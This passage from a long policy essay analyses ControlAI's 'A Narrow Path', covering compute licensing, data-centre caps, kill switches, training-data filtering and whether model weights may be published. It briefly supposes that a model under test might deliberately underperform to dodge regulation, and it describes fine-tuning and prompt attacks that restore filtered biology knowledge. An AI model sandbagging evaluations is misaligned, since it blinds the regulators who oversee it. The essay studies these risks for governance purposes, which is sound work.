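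A strict reading of the rule on unbounded systems would therefore rule out every current general-purpose model. On a loose reading, a developer would name a few dangers, test for each and explain the results. The large companies had promised roughly that much by 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) found that every company policy it studied set capability thresholds, for example for help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or automated AI research. The policies also call for evaluations, typically during training and before and after deployment, and set conditions for halting development. A regulator that accepted the same evidence would make these promises enforceable but learn little more about the models.

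Apollo Research, which works on AI evaluations and governance, argues that an approach based on capabilities is not yet mature enough for systematic governance. It would rather start with factors outside the model, such as where people deploy it, which tools and resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do. This favours the escape ban over the ban on unbounded systems, because an inspector can find out which networks a model is connected to without first determining how capable it is.

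Miotti thinks general systems can be bounded in principle. He expects the means to come from better interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, or from new ways of designing and training them. The law would leave developers free to find their own method. Miotti makes an exception for the extreme case of what he calls "God-like AI", whose limits he thinks would be very hard to predict. *Bounded AI might be viable* develops a similar idea. The aim is a system that is very capable in useful ways but too weak in other ways to be dangerous.

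This could work where the useful and the dangerous abilities are separate. An accounting assistant doesn't need to know how to culture viruses. But escaping from a computer system takes programming and a good understanding of networks, and companies train their models hard in both because customers pay for them. Miotti may well be right that a bound is possible, but a regulator cannot approve a model based on a method that doesn't exist yet. Until someone finds such a method, the strict reading amounts to a ban on new general-purpose models.

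A less drastic rule would scale the requirements to each system's risk. The Future of Life Institute has proposed sorting systems into risk tiers by how autonomous, general and intelligent they are. It put OpenAI's o3 in Tier 2, for example, because the model combined human-level reasoning with great generality. Requirements would range from registration to a safety case, depending on the tier. This would free developers of simpler systems from unnecessary requirements, but those building the most capable ones would still have to prove that their systems lack a given ability.

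### Filtering the training data

Removing dangerous material from the training data is the most concrete method so far for limiting a general model's abilities, and it is close to Miotti's chemistry example. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text). They trained one model on unfiltered data and the others on versions without documents on biology that could help with weapons.

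The filter worked in up to two stages. A program first searched each document for blocklisted terms and passed about 92% of documents. A small language model then classified the rest, so that harmless biology could stay in. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. In the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, 8.4% of the main training set.

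O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on fairly harmless biology questions that serve as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. On the harder format, in which the model has to assess each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop. The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the finished models, or training them further, on biothreat-related text. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand.

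That resistance is useful evidence for a safety justification even when the developer never publishes the weights. Safety training often suppresses a capability without removing it, so a little fine-tuning can restore it. If thousands of steps of fine-tuning fail to bring it back, the model probably never had it. But the attack used only 300 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the models' original training data, and took 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues think good data would be harder to get than computing power. The project that produced their biology dataset and related tests cost over $200,000, and real weapons data would be harder to assemble.

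Filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking, which scrambles how a model processes harmful material, prevented this, but every defence failed when the attack combined fine-tuning with text in the prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of AI safety methods, warns that a model can also gain a missing capability through online search. O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a model can look the material up, so can a person, which limits how much the model adds. That is less reassuring if the model is much better than the person at combining the information.

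In Miotti's chemistry example, the regulator would therefore have to check what the model can read while it is running, as well as whether its training data is clean. Developers who keep control of their models could benefit from this by giving trusted users a model connected to a database of sensitive biology and everyone else the same model without it.

Later work has made filtering stronger. O'Brien and colleagues removed whole documents, but Rathi and Radford remove individual tokens, so a useful page can stay in the training data without its one dangerous sentence. They tested this by filtering out medical content. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. When they filtered whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored around chance on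 two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because frontier models are far larger.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, go further by training against the unwanted knowledge. Between ordinary training steps, they adjust the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text. An attacker then needed over 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens to restore the knowledge in a billion-parameter model as after filtering alone. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tries to confine the unwanted knowledge to one part of a model so that developers can remove it. The largest model tested had only 254 million parameters, and this method too is expected to fail when a user supplies the information.

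All these models are small. Each of the *Deep Ignorance* models took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train, by the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token. ControlAI's brief would require a licence for training runs of 10^25 FLOP or more, which is over 400 times as much. The experiments measured knowledge of biology or medicine, mostly by exam questions or by how well the model predicted text, and none tested real weapons capabilities.

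The kind of ability is a bigger obstacle to filtering than size. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents but not for general tendencies. In earlier studies, filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to attack. A developer can't prevent escape by removing a specific set of facts, and a filter strict enough to prevent it would have to remove so much about computers that the model could no longer write useful software. Filtering can therefore support a justification about biological weapons, but it does very little to help enforce the plan's bans on escape and self-improvement.

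### A company's own review and a legal precondition

OpenAI has now adopted something that resembles the safety justification. *Managing frontier AI risk* introduces safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. The first review comes earlier than many proposals would require, and it covers models that the public never sees. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases, so the reviews seem to have some effect.

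They lack an outside authority. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and defines "safe enough" as posing no unacceptable risk. A company that reviews itself also decides which risks are unacceptable, although it profits from the release and most of the people at risk do not. Under A Narrow Path, the regulator would make that decision. Miotti had already argued in *Taking control* (2023), written with Wasil, that voluntary commitments were inadequate for dangers of this size.

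The difference matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it usually will be with current methods. A company can look at an ambiguous result, judge the danger to be small and go ahead. METR and Anthropic's dispute over whether Anthropic's models had crossed a threshold for automated research shows how easily informed people can disagree about such a result. If the law requires a justification first, the company cannot go ahead on an ambiguous result. The rule would also apply to competitors, so a careful company would not fall behind by waiting.

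A legal precondition could still become a formality. The regulator would depend on the developer for access to the model and for much of the expertise, and it would face strong pressure to approve products that people want. Risk cases written by outsiders would help, provided the outsiders could see the same evidence as the developer. A government starting now could require developers to prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability where they have a way to do so. Filtering and fine-tuning tests may make this possible for knowledge of biological weapons. To guard against escape, the government would do better to inspect the environment the model runs in, assume that the model can do more than tests have shown, and limit what it can reach.

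## Licensing data centres, training runs and uses

A regulator can enforce A Narrow Path's bans only if it knows who is building large models and on which machines. The plan's licensing system would give the regulator this information and let it refuse permission before a model exists. The numbers appear in ControlAI's briefs for lawmakers and in its *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), a letter to the White House that cites the plan.

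### Three licences

Suppose a company wants to train a large language model and sell it to hospitals as an assistant for doctors. Under ControlAI's scheme, the project would need three licences:

| Licence | Who needs it | What the holder must do |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres operating above 10^17 FLOP/s | Track its hardware and check its customers |
| Training | Developers planning a training run of more than 10^25 FLOP | Present a detailed plan for reducing risks, with a procedure for shutting the system down |
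| Application | Developers building a product on a licensed model | Declare what the product is for and which sector will use it |

The company needs a compute licence only if it runs its own data centre. If it rents chips, the cloud provider holds the licence and must carry out "know-your-customer" checks, much as a bank does before it opens an account. For the training licence, the versions of the brief for the UK and other countries require both the safety justification and a plan that matches the commitments AI companies made at the Seoul AI Summit in 2024.

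The application licence would affect the most people, because it covers every product built on a licensed model. It also covers changes to the model itself, particularly those that make it more capable. ControlAI explains in a footnote that it wants this licence because some leaders in Congress would prefer to regulate AI sector by sector, which a company could exploit by building a dangerous general-purpose model and seeking approval for only one narrow use.

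A regulator could not examine so many products individually, so ControlAI proposes automatic approval for any application that closely resembles a licensed one and brings no significant gain in capability. The hospital assistant would still need whatever approval medical products need. But small software firms have no good way to measure whether their changes have made a model significantly more capable, so the regulator would probably have to accept their word and check a sample.

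The briefs contain no exemption for narrow AI and rely on size to keep most narrow systems out. A hospital that trains a small network to find tumours would use far less than 10^25 FLOP and need no training licence, but a protein model that took more than 10^25 FLOP would need the same licence as a chatbot. This is a little strict, since the protein model's developer could easily make a good safety case. But an exemption would force the regulator to decide what counts as narrow before it had seen any evidence, and would give companies an incentive to describe their models as narrow.

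*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the threshold for a training licence, and GPT-2 at 2 × 10^21. It also considers a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP possible by 2030. The threshold covers models of GPT-4's size but excludes most work by universities and small firms. It would also have excluded DeepSeek-V3, a capable Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

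The licensing threshold for data centres is low enough that many operators would have to apply even though they could not train a frontier model in a reasonable time. Training a model of GPT-4's size in 100 days, with the chips achieving 40% of their theoretical speed, takes a capacity of nearly 6 × 10^18 FLOP/s, almost 60 times the threshold.

### Who decides, and what they can do

ControlAI wants Congress to turn the US AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in November 2023, into a permanent regulator outside the Department of Commerce. Several commissioners, nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate, would run it. Neither party could hold more than half the seats plus one, and staggered terms would prevent any President from replacing all the commissioners at once.

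The regulator's expert board, which could order shutdowns, would also set the thresholds after consulting industry, the intelligence agencies and the military. It could therefore change the 10^25 figure without a new law. ControlAI doesn't say whether the commissioners could overrule the board.

The regulator could charge fees to the companies it regulates, as ControlAI notes the Food and Drug Administration does with drug makers. That would protect it if Congress cut its budget. But only a few companies train models above 10^25 FLOP, and a regulator that depended on their fees would lose income if it stopped them from training. It would be safer to charge for each application, whether or not the regulator grants it, and to collect most of the money from data centres, which are far more numerous.

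In the UK, ControlAI would put an "independent" regulator under the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. This regulator would have noticeably less protection from politics than its American counterpart. The brief doesn't propose commissioners with staggered terms, as the American plan does, and it includes nothing to keep a minister who wants AI investment out of licensing decisions.

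ControlAI's general brief has only one sentence on the regulator's power to revoke licences, delete systems and prosecute. Its later draft law for the UK, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, is much more detailed. Under the bill, anyone who intentionally or recklessly works towards superintelligence could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, with further daily fines if it carried on. Employees who took part could also be guilty, unless they could show that they neither intended nor could reasonably have known what they were contributing to.

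Neither the briefs nor the bill's penalties for these offences include dissolving a company. Dissolution may be unnecessary, because after a conviction the court would have to order the forfeiture of the relevant weights, training data, source code and hardware, and normally their destruction. An AI company that lost all of these would have little left.

The bill also relies much less on compute. The government would designate and monitor the important suppliers of computing power, but the offences depend on what an AI system can do. For example, a company would commit an offence by deliberately training a model to get better at breaking into computer systems on its own, even if it wanted the model for defence. Developers that sell AI for cybersecurity work would find this very hard to comply with. Figueiredo (2026) reported in September, in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*,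 that the UK government will not back the bill.

### Customer checks and the shutdown switch

Cloud providers are well placed to notice a large training run because they know how many chips a customer has rented and for how long. Multiplying these two numbers by the speed of a chip gives the most computation the customer could have done. The provider can calculate this without looking at the customer's code or data, so customers give up little privacy.

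Finding out what the computation was for is harder. The ControlAI bill would require designated providers to record each customer's identity, how much computing power it received and what it was for, "so far as is known to the provider". A customer planning an illegal run would presumably lie about the purpose. Providers would also have to report suspicions to the government, but the amounts of computing power in the register would be more useful, because a customer cannot easily lie to a provider about how many of the provider's chips it is using.

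A commenter on the announcement by Miotti and colleagues worried that a compute provider or developer would hesitate to shut down a dangerous model, because doing so would be costly and painful for the company. The commenter suggested giving the off switch to the regulator and letting companies sue for damages if the regulator used it needlessly. In a later edit, the commenter guessed that this was already the intention, and that companies would handle shutdowns only until chips have controls built in.

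The commenter is right about the incentives. A company that shuts down loses revenue immediately, while the harm it prevents would fall mostly on other people. Letting companies sue is sensible, as long as the public pays the damages and officials are not personally liable. Otherwise the regulator would hesitate for the same reason the company does. But a switch that lets a government turn off data centres remotely would attract hackers and hostile states, especially once hospitals and banks depend on those data centres.

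ControlAI has since supported a compromise, the *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, which would let a government minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency, as a last resort. ControlAI worked on it with the MP Alex Sobel, and more than ten MPs from several parties support it. The operator's staff would still carry out the shutdown, which avoids the danger of a remote switch but is slower. OpenAI's internal halt system works in under a minute. The best arrangement for now would probably be to make every large operator maintain a system like that, test it in front of inspectors and use it whenever the company or the regulator orders it.

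### Controls on the chips

Chips themselves could eventually enforce the licences. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute that a chip might check whether a training run has authorisation, whether the developer's licence is still valid and how much computing power the run has used. He called this the gold standard for countries that want to verify each other's compliance, and said it would allow much closer monitoring than inspectors have for nuclear material.

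Keep the Future Human, an essay by Anthony Aguirre (2025), describes chips that perform a set amount of training or inference (running a finished model) and then stop until they receive new permission. If each allowance is small, the regulator can turn off a model in an emergency by withholding the next one. Nobody has to make the painful decision to shut the model down, since the chips stop by default. However, a fault in the permission system could also stop every legitimate user.

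*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) assessed the technology that A Narrow Path and four other plans would need, and found that such chips were not ready. It rated on-chip monitoring "low", meaning that there were no working prototypes and important aspects were still undefined. Using special hardware to locate chips got the same rating. Tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres and setting compute thresholds were all rated "high", meaning that there was no technical obstacle to them.

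In 2026 the think tank IFP was still calling for a consortium to develop prototypes and build a first fully verifiable data centre, so governments probably won't be able to enforce a licence through chip controls soon. Miotti thinks they can start without them, using in-person inspections and signs that outsiders can check, such as a data centre's electricity use. This seems right, and it would also work for chips that companies already own.

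### The data-centre cap and breakout time

A company might ignore its licence conditions and start a forbidden run in a data centre that already has the chips. A Narrow Path therefore proposes capping the capacity of each data centre as well as the size of each training run. Miotti borrows the idea of "breakout time" from nuclear arms control. If each data centre is small enough, a company that breaks the rules would need so long to train a forbidden model that governments would have time to notice and respond. Checking compliance with the cap requires no new technology, because people can count the chips.

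The calculation is simple:

time = training compute / (capacity × utilization)

Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so the run achieves only a share of their theoretical speed, called utilization. For example, a data centre with a capacity of 10^18 FLOP/s and 40% utilization would take 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days, to perform 10^25 FLOP. If better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with a third of the computation, the time would fall to about 97 days.

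Training would take longer at ControlAI's licensing thresholds. The largest data centre allowed without a licence, at 10^17 FLOP/s, would need 3.2 years at full speed, or 7.9 years at 40% utilization, to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold for licensing a model. The data centre threshold may be so low because it prevents any single unlicensed data centre from training a model that needs a licence without running for years.

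The cap is separate from the 10^17 figure. Miotti described it only as "a pretty high limit" that would mean a rule-breaker needed years to complete a forbidden training run, even after smuggling in more chips. A regulator could choose a number by solving the equation for capacity. If it wanted to forbid runs of 10^27 FLOP and have two years' warning of one, the cap would be about 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, assuming 40% utilization. A data centre of that size could still train a licensed model of 10^25 FLOP in about a week.

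Keeping the cap up to date would be much harder than choosing it. If algorithms became three times as efficient, the regulator would have to cut the cap by two thirds to keep the same two years. It can lower the limit on training runs by issuing a new rule, but lowering the cap would require operators to remove or disable two thirds of the chips in a data centre built to the old cap. Operators would fight that in court. Setting the cap well below what seems necessary at first would avoid some of these fights.

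*AI Breakout Time* proposes that governments choose a minimum time that a skilled, well-funded team should need to get from permitted capabilities to gravely dangerous ones, and then set other limits to preserve it. The advantage is that this protects the warning time, which is what matters. But someone would have to estimate how close permitted models are to the dangerous capabilities, and the plan uses compute because nobody can measure that closeness well.

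### Better algorithms

One commenter thought the plan's main weakness was that regulating and monitoring large data centres does not easily block algorithmic progress. A few people with a modest number of chips can develop a better algorithm, and inspectors who watch only big facilities will not see it. The commenter had just written a rival plan, *A Path to Human Autonomy*, and took the objection further in *Proactive If-Then Safety Cases*. Both posts are on the forum LessWrong.

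The plan is meant to last 20 years, but even moderate progress in algorithms would quickly make its thresholds less effective. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient every year. After one year, a developer could match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP using about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly what DeepSeek-V3 took. After five years, the developer would need only about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, less than twice what each of the small models in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments took.

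Breakout times also shrink, and a rule-breaker can shorten them further by waiting before starting to train. A run started today in an unlicensed data centre would take 7.9 years. At the same rate of progress, someone who waited two years and then trained for about eleven months would have an equally capable model after 2.9 years. During the first two years, there would be no illegal run for an inspector to find.

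*Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* concludes that, because costs are falling, licensing would help for a few years at most. After that, too many people could afford to build dangerous models for anyone to police them. Some laws already define AI systems by training compute, and *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) similarly argues that more efficient training may make those definitions unsustainable.

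Regulators shouldn't reject compute thresholds just because they may become outdated. LawAI's *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* accept that this may happen, but point out that governments draw lines across continuous quantities in every area of policy and that thresholds help keep rules proportionate. Regulators can lower the thresholds as techniques improve, in line with Miotti's 2023 proposal, but this only works for a while. Each reduction brings in more developers with less money for compliance, and eventually the regulator has to license university departments.

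The US keeps its definition current in a different way. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes a framework, voluntary in name, that covers models at least as capable as the most advanced ones available. The threshold rises as the frontier advances, which is the wrong direction for A Narrow Path's purposes, because models that once needed scrutiny are no longer covered even though they are as dangerous as before.

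Miotti answers that the plan does not rely on compute alone. Its bans apply no matter how little compute a model used, and the remote-worker test would catch a model that becomes generally capable while under the compute threshold.

This reply is reasonable but doesn't fully answer the objection. The plan would still let people look for, publish and use better algorithms without limit. Even with the ban on AI improving AI in force, the thresholds would probably keep losing effectiveness about as fast as before 2026.

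Other proposals, such as *The Closing Window* (2026), combine a compute threshold with restrictions on research that would undermine it, including research that makes AI more capable in general. Barnett and colleagues say enforcement could include tracking leading researchers and monitoring their computers. They rate the technology for tracking people as ready, but defining which research to forbid would still take significant work. Enforcement would also mean treating some computer scientists as most countries treat people who work on nuclear weapons. ControlAI has good reasons to avoid restricting research, but without such restrictions its thresholds are likely to fail well before 20 years are up unless the regulator keeps lowering them.

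### Computation at the time of use

The training licence also doesn't account for the extra computation that models such as o1 use while answering. Docker asked Miotti whether this would invalidate the whole approach. Miotti replied that it challenges compute governance but doesn't invalidate it, and again pointed to the bans that don't depend on compute.

The other two licences help more than Miotti's answer suggests. The compute licence depends on a data centre's capacity, not its use, so it would cover a centre that only runs finished models. And if extra computation makes a licensed model significantly more capable, its developer would no longer qualify for automatic approval of the application licence. But the scheme sets no number that would trigger either rule. A company could run a model just under the training threshold on an enormous amount of hardware, and no compute rule would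 require it to tell the regulator how capable the combination was.

Keep the Future Human fills this gap with two limits, for example 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP/s for inference. The essay also offers a way to count all the computation behind an answer, including fine-tuning. A Narrow Path could add an inference limit fairly easily, because data centres with a compute licence would already be tracking their hardware. But the limit could also restrict companies that need a lot of inference only because they serve millions of ordinary users. A fair limit would have to apply to the computation behind each task or each group of cooperating agents, and only the company running them can measure that.

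### Training over several sites

The cap on each data centre assumes that a rule-breaker uses only one. Docker asked about an actor who spreads a training run over a hundred data centres to hide its size. Miotti said this is inefficient, because chips must constantly exchange information during training and the internet is far slower than the cables inside a building. He thought international monitoring and sanctions against those who cheat could solve the rest of the problem, even without on-chip controls.

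Ten data centres that each stay just under the licensing threshold have a combined 10^18 FLOP/s. By the breakout formula, they would reach 10^25 FLOP in 290 days if they could work together at 40% utilization, compared with 7.9 years for one data centre alone. If slow connections cut utilization to 10%, the ten would need 3.2 years. The low compute threshold therefore protects against this kind of evasion only while training over the internet remains slow, and researchers are trying to make it faster. *The Closing Window* proposes restricting that research as well.

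A better defence would be to add up capacity by customer or owner as well as by building. A regulator could compare licensed providers' customer registers and notice when the same company rents from several of them. This would miss rentals from unlicensed data centres, which keep no register, and companies that use a dozen others to hide their identity. A regulator worried about this could require smaller data centres to register and keep the full licence for larger ones.

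### The remote-worker test in late 2026

The remote-worker test is Miotti's main safeguard against relying on compute alone. Governments would give AI systems the same tasks as people who work remotely and see where the systems fail. If a system did better than the remote workers, the regulator would treat it as if it had crossed a compute threshold. Remote workers are a convenient comparison because they do their jobs through a computer, as an AI would. Miotti prefers real work to benchmarks because developers often train their models to do well on benchmarks, and because he wants to compare AI with people, not with other AI. ControlAI's briefs mention "general intelligence benchmarks" alongside the compute thresholds without naming any, and this test could be one.

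Docker thought that online freelance marketplaces might produce the result on their own, once AI began to win contracts from people. This would be easy to observe but hard to interpret, because a client might choose an AI that does slightly worse work for a hundredth of the price. Miotti wants governments to design a formal test with help from economists and the public AI safety institutes. Governments would have to decide which occupations to include, how good the human workers should be and how long each task should take, and these choices could easily determine the outcome.

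In software, the strongest models of late 2026 would very probably pass. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* describes AI as superhuman at many aspects of software development, where its capabilities double every seven months, and of cybersecurity, where they double every five. Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks that take a person about two working days, and newer models were out by the autumn. A freelance programmer with a clear specification would struggle to compete with these models.

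The result for remote work as a whole is less certain. Most measurements cover programming and other tasks whose answers a computer can check. A remote project manager or designer has to find out what a client wants and notice when the plan is wrong. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with its staff's, and the results suggest that this kind of judgement is harder for AI. AI could therefore still fail a test that required it to beat people in every occupation, but it might pass one that averaged across occupations.

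If passing the test only meant that a model needed a training licence, it would change little for the largest models, because any model bigger than GPT-4 needs that licence anyway. It would matter for an efficient model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, which could otherwise reach the market without one. The consequences would be far greater if governments banned models that passed. Miotti said that AI as generally capable as a human would already be in "danger territory", because it could do AI research and speed up its own replacement. A government that took this literally would have to decide whether being better than people at software alone is enough for a ban, and the companies' most valuable products would depend on that decision.

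The test also has the disadvantage that a regulator can run it only once the model exists, whereas it can work out the size of a training run before the run begins. A model might deliberately underperform, and a developer who wants to avoid a licence would have little reason to help it do well. Annual testing would be far too slow, because software capabilities that double every seven months more than triple in a year, and cyber capabilities that double every five months grow about fivefold. The regulator would need to test during training and again before the developer's own staff began to use the model.

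## Deciding whether model weights may be published

The plan's licences work only if the regulator can find whoever runs a model and order them to stop. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone who has downloaded them can run the model on their own machines. A Narrow Path could be clearer about whether developers may do this. The executive summary by Miotti and colleagues doesn't mention weights, and neither does ControlAI's brief on a national regulator. According to its full title, ControlAI's UK bill would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. The title doesn't mention publication, but it hardly needs to, because a developer would have broken the ban on development before it had any weights to publish.

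Miotti made the most direct statement on open-source AI when the Future of Life Institute asked him whether the plan would limit it. He replied that "sufficiently powerful" systems cannot be allowed to spread ungoverned, but he didn't say how powerful a system would have to be. A developer would have to infer whether a particular model's weights may be published from rules that ControlAI wrote for other purposes.

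### Non-proliferation

Miotti gave his answer while discussing non-proliferation, the first condition of Phase 1. He takes the idea from arms control. The more people and countries have a dangerous technology, the more chances something has to go wrong, which he describes as multiplying the risk by the number of actors. Monitoring also becomes harder. Agreements are harder to maintain too, because a government that has limited its own AI will wonder why it should continue while others rush ahead.

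Multiplying the risk per holder by the number of holders gives nearly the right total while that total is small. If each of n holders has an independent chance p of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 0.1%, ten holders create a yearly risk of about 1%, and 10,000 holders make a disaster almost certain. These numbers are illustrative, and p would not stay the same as the number of holders grew. The first ten would probably be governments and large companies with a lot to lose, but Miotti points out that a world of 8 billion people includes terrorists, sociopaths and rogue states. Some of the new holders would also use the technology for defence, which would lower the risk from everyone else.

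Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use the term more narrowly in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They want to keep AI that could be used as a weapon away from terrorists and small pariah states, while the great powers deter each other by threatening to sabotage dangerous projects. They would track chips, protect the weights of the most advanced systems from theft, and have AI companies detect malicious use, much as firms that make DNA to order screen for known pathogens. Miotti's version covers more countries and companies, but publishing weights would defeat both. Guarding weights against theft is pointless if the developer publishes them, and a company can screen requests only to models it runs itself.

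Miotti distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones. He said that very few of the most powerful models have a real open-source licence, and that someone at home could not get the computing power that Meta has to rebuild one. A person who downloads an open-weight model can use and alter it, including for harm, but often can't check how the developer made it, so users get only some of the benefits of open source. Miotti considers proliferation "untenable" above a certain level of capability and danger.

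Miotti also compares computing power to uranium, since both are physical, expensive and fairly easy to track. Weights, unlike uranium, can be copied, and a trillion of them, stored at one byte each, fit on a one-terabyte drive. Anyone who downloads them also skips training, the stage at which the plan's controls on chips are strongest.

### Surveillance now or later

Miotti says he understands people who oppose the plan in good faith because they fear global surveillance, but he argues that spreading powerful AI now will lead to more surveillance later. If every house contained technology as dangerous as a nuclear weapon, either the state would watch people far more closely than it does today or people would die in a nuclear war. He would rather have governments control a few large facilities and leave people's private lives alone. He thinks much more invasive measures might still be worth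 it if dangerous AI had already spread, since the alternative would be dying.

Running a model takes far less hardware than training one, which supports his argument. Producing a token takes roughly two operations for each weight the model uses, so a model that uses 100 billion weights per token and writes 20 tokens a second needs about 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s. ControlAI would license data centres above 10^17 FLOP/s, so an operator just below that limit could in theory hold 25,000 conversations at once. Real chips would support far fewer, but still enough for a criminal group. To stop people from using a published model, a government would have to monitor much smaller machines than it would to stop illegal training.

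However, the argument has little bearing on the models that developers publish today. The model-sharing site Hugging Face already hosts thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models with every safeguard deliberately removed, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. Governments haven't responded by inspecting home computers. The choice Miotti describes arises only when a model is so dangerous that governments cannot tolerate its use, and he offers no way to tell when a model is that dangerous.

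Keeping weights private also involves surveillance, by AI companies instead of the state, because the companies can examine what their customers do. In The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*, Amodei says AI companies know from their usage data that people are already trying to misuse closed models for cyber and biological attacks. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home has a degree of privacy that a company can deny to users of its hosted chatbot. Miotti's plan would protect people's privacy from governments better than their privacy from AI companies.

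A ban on publication might also only postpone the problem, because the plan leaves people free to look for better algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, which is far from certain, ten years of progress would cut the compute needed for a training run from 10^25 FLOP to about 1.7 × 10^20. A machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s, roughly the speed of one high-end AI chip, could do that in about five days at 40% utilization. Governments would then face Miotti's choice even if nobody had ever published a dangerous model. Refusing publication in doubtful cases is still sensible, since a government can allow publication later but can't undo it.

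### A chatbot above the training threshold

Suppose a company has trained a general model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and wants to publish its weights. A model that size needs a training licence, and to get one the company had to submit a procedure for shutting the model down if the risk became unacceptable. The company can follow this procedure on its own servers, but not on the servers of others who download the weights. ControlAI's brief doesn't specify that the procedure must cover every copy, but a regulator could reasonably refuse publication solely because the company couldn't shut down copies held by others.

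Publishing the weights also makes it harder to justify a model's safety. A company that keeps its weights private can argue either that the model lacks a dangerous ability or that it won't use that ability. Publication undermines the second argument because, as Transformer notes, altering a published model to behave in ways its developer didn't intend takes little expertise or money. Evidence that the model refuses dangerous requests therefore does very little to show that it is safe to publish. Filtering dangerous information out of the training data is more promising, at least for biological weapons, but anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model for longer than the developer did in its tests, or put the missing information into the prompt.

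The escape ban is the hardest rule to reconcile with publication. It applies to a model's "designated environments", and a published model has none, because each person who downloads it decides where it runs and what it can reach. Either the rule no longer applies, or the developer broke it by publishing. The second reading fits the plan's purpose much better, and it would rule out publishing any general model that could get around a computer system's limits. A regulator that followed ControlAI's rules would therefore probably refuse to let this company publish, although none of the rules mentions publication.

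If the regulator did allow publication, others would soon alter the model. Under the brief, a firm that fine-tunes a licensed model and sells the result needs an application licence, so the firm would answer for its own changes. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* supports this approach, objecting that the debate often treats the decision to release a model as the only one that counts. The approach works for identifiable businesses, but someone who strips out the safeguards anonymously will not apply for a licence. The original developer can predict that people will do this, and has full control at the moment of release. It would be fair to hold the developer responsible for whatever others can bring out of the model with little effort, and whoever alters it responsible for the rest.

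Revoking the licence after the weights are published would affect only some copies of the model. Licensed data centres would have to stop hosting it, and their customer records would show who had been using it. The emergency shutdown power that ControlAI supports in Britain would cover only data centres in the UK, and the regulator could delete only the systems it found. A closed model can be shut down completely. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes how a US order made one unavailable.

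### A cheaper model that passes the remote-worker test

A start-up with better algorithms might train a general model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the amount that requires a licence, and find that it outperforms remote workers. Miotti would treat this model as if it had crossed the compute threshold. It would then face the same obstacles as the larger chatbot, and a regulator would have even more reason to refuse publication, because Miotti considers AI dangerous once it is as generally capable as a human.

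The brief doesn't require developers to submit an unlicensed model for testing before they publish it. If a start-up puts the weights online on the day training ends, the regulator will hear about the model at the same time as everyone else, too late to do anything about most of the copies. It is also unclear who would be responsible for later alterations, because the application licence covers products built on a *licensed* model. ControlAI could fix both problems by requiring tests before publication for all but the smallest general models. Hosted models could go on sale sooner, because their developers can still withdraw them.

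Even a careful test may not settle whether a model's weights are safe to publish, because a model that lacks a dangerous ability today could show it later. In the comments on *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control*, a LessWrong post about open-source AI, one reader argued that the only sensible policy was to avoid open models that can do AI research in the wild, and to stop before a model can fully replicate and adapt by itself. Another replied that this was not enough, because people can draw out a published model's hidden abilities much later, after frontier models have acquired them. That reader gave the example of Llama-3-405B, a large model from Meta that had become extremely cheap to fine-tune.

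This reply is convincing, so a regulator should refuse publication to models that only just fail the test. It is hard to tell how wide the margin should be, because that depends on fine-tuning methods nobody has invented yet. For the same reason, it would be harsh to punish the start-up for what someone does to its model three years later. A company that keeps its weights private can test the model again whenever a new method appears, and withdraw it if necessary.

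### A narrow biology model

The rules are weakest for a model that designs proteins and predicts their effects on the body. None of the plan's measures against superintelligence would stop such a model. It may take less than 10^25 FLOP to train, in which case it needs no licence. It would fail almost every task in a remote-worker test, and its developer could easily show that it won't escape or improve itself.

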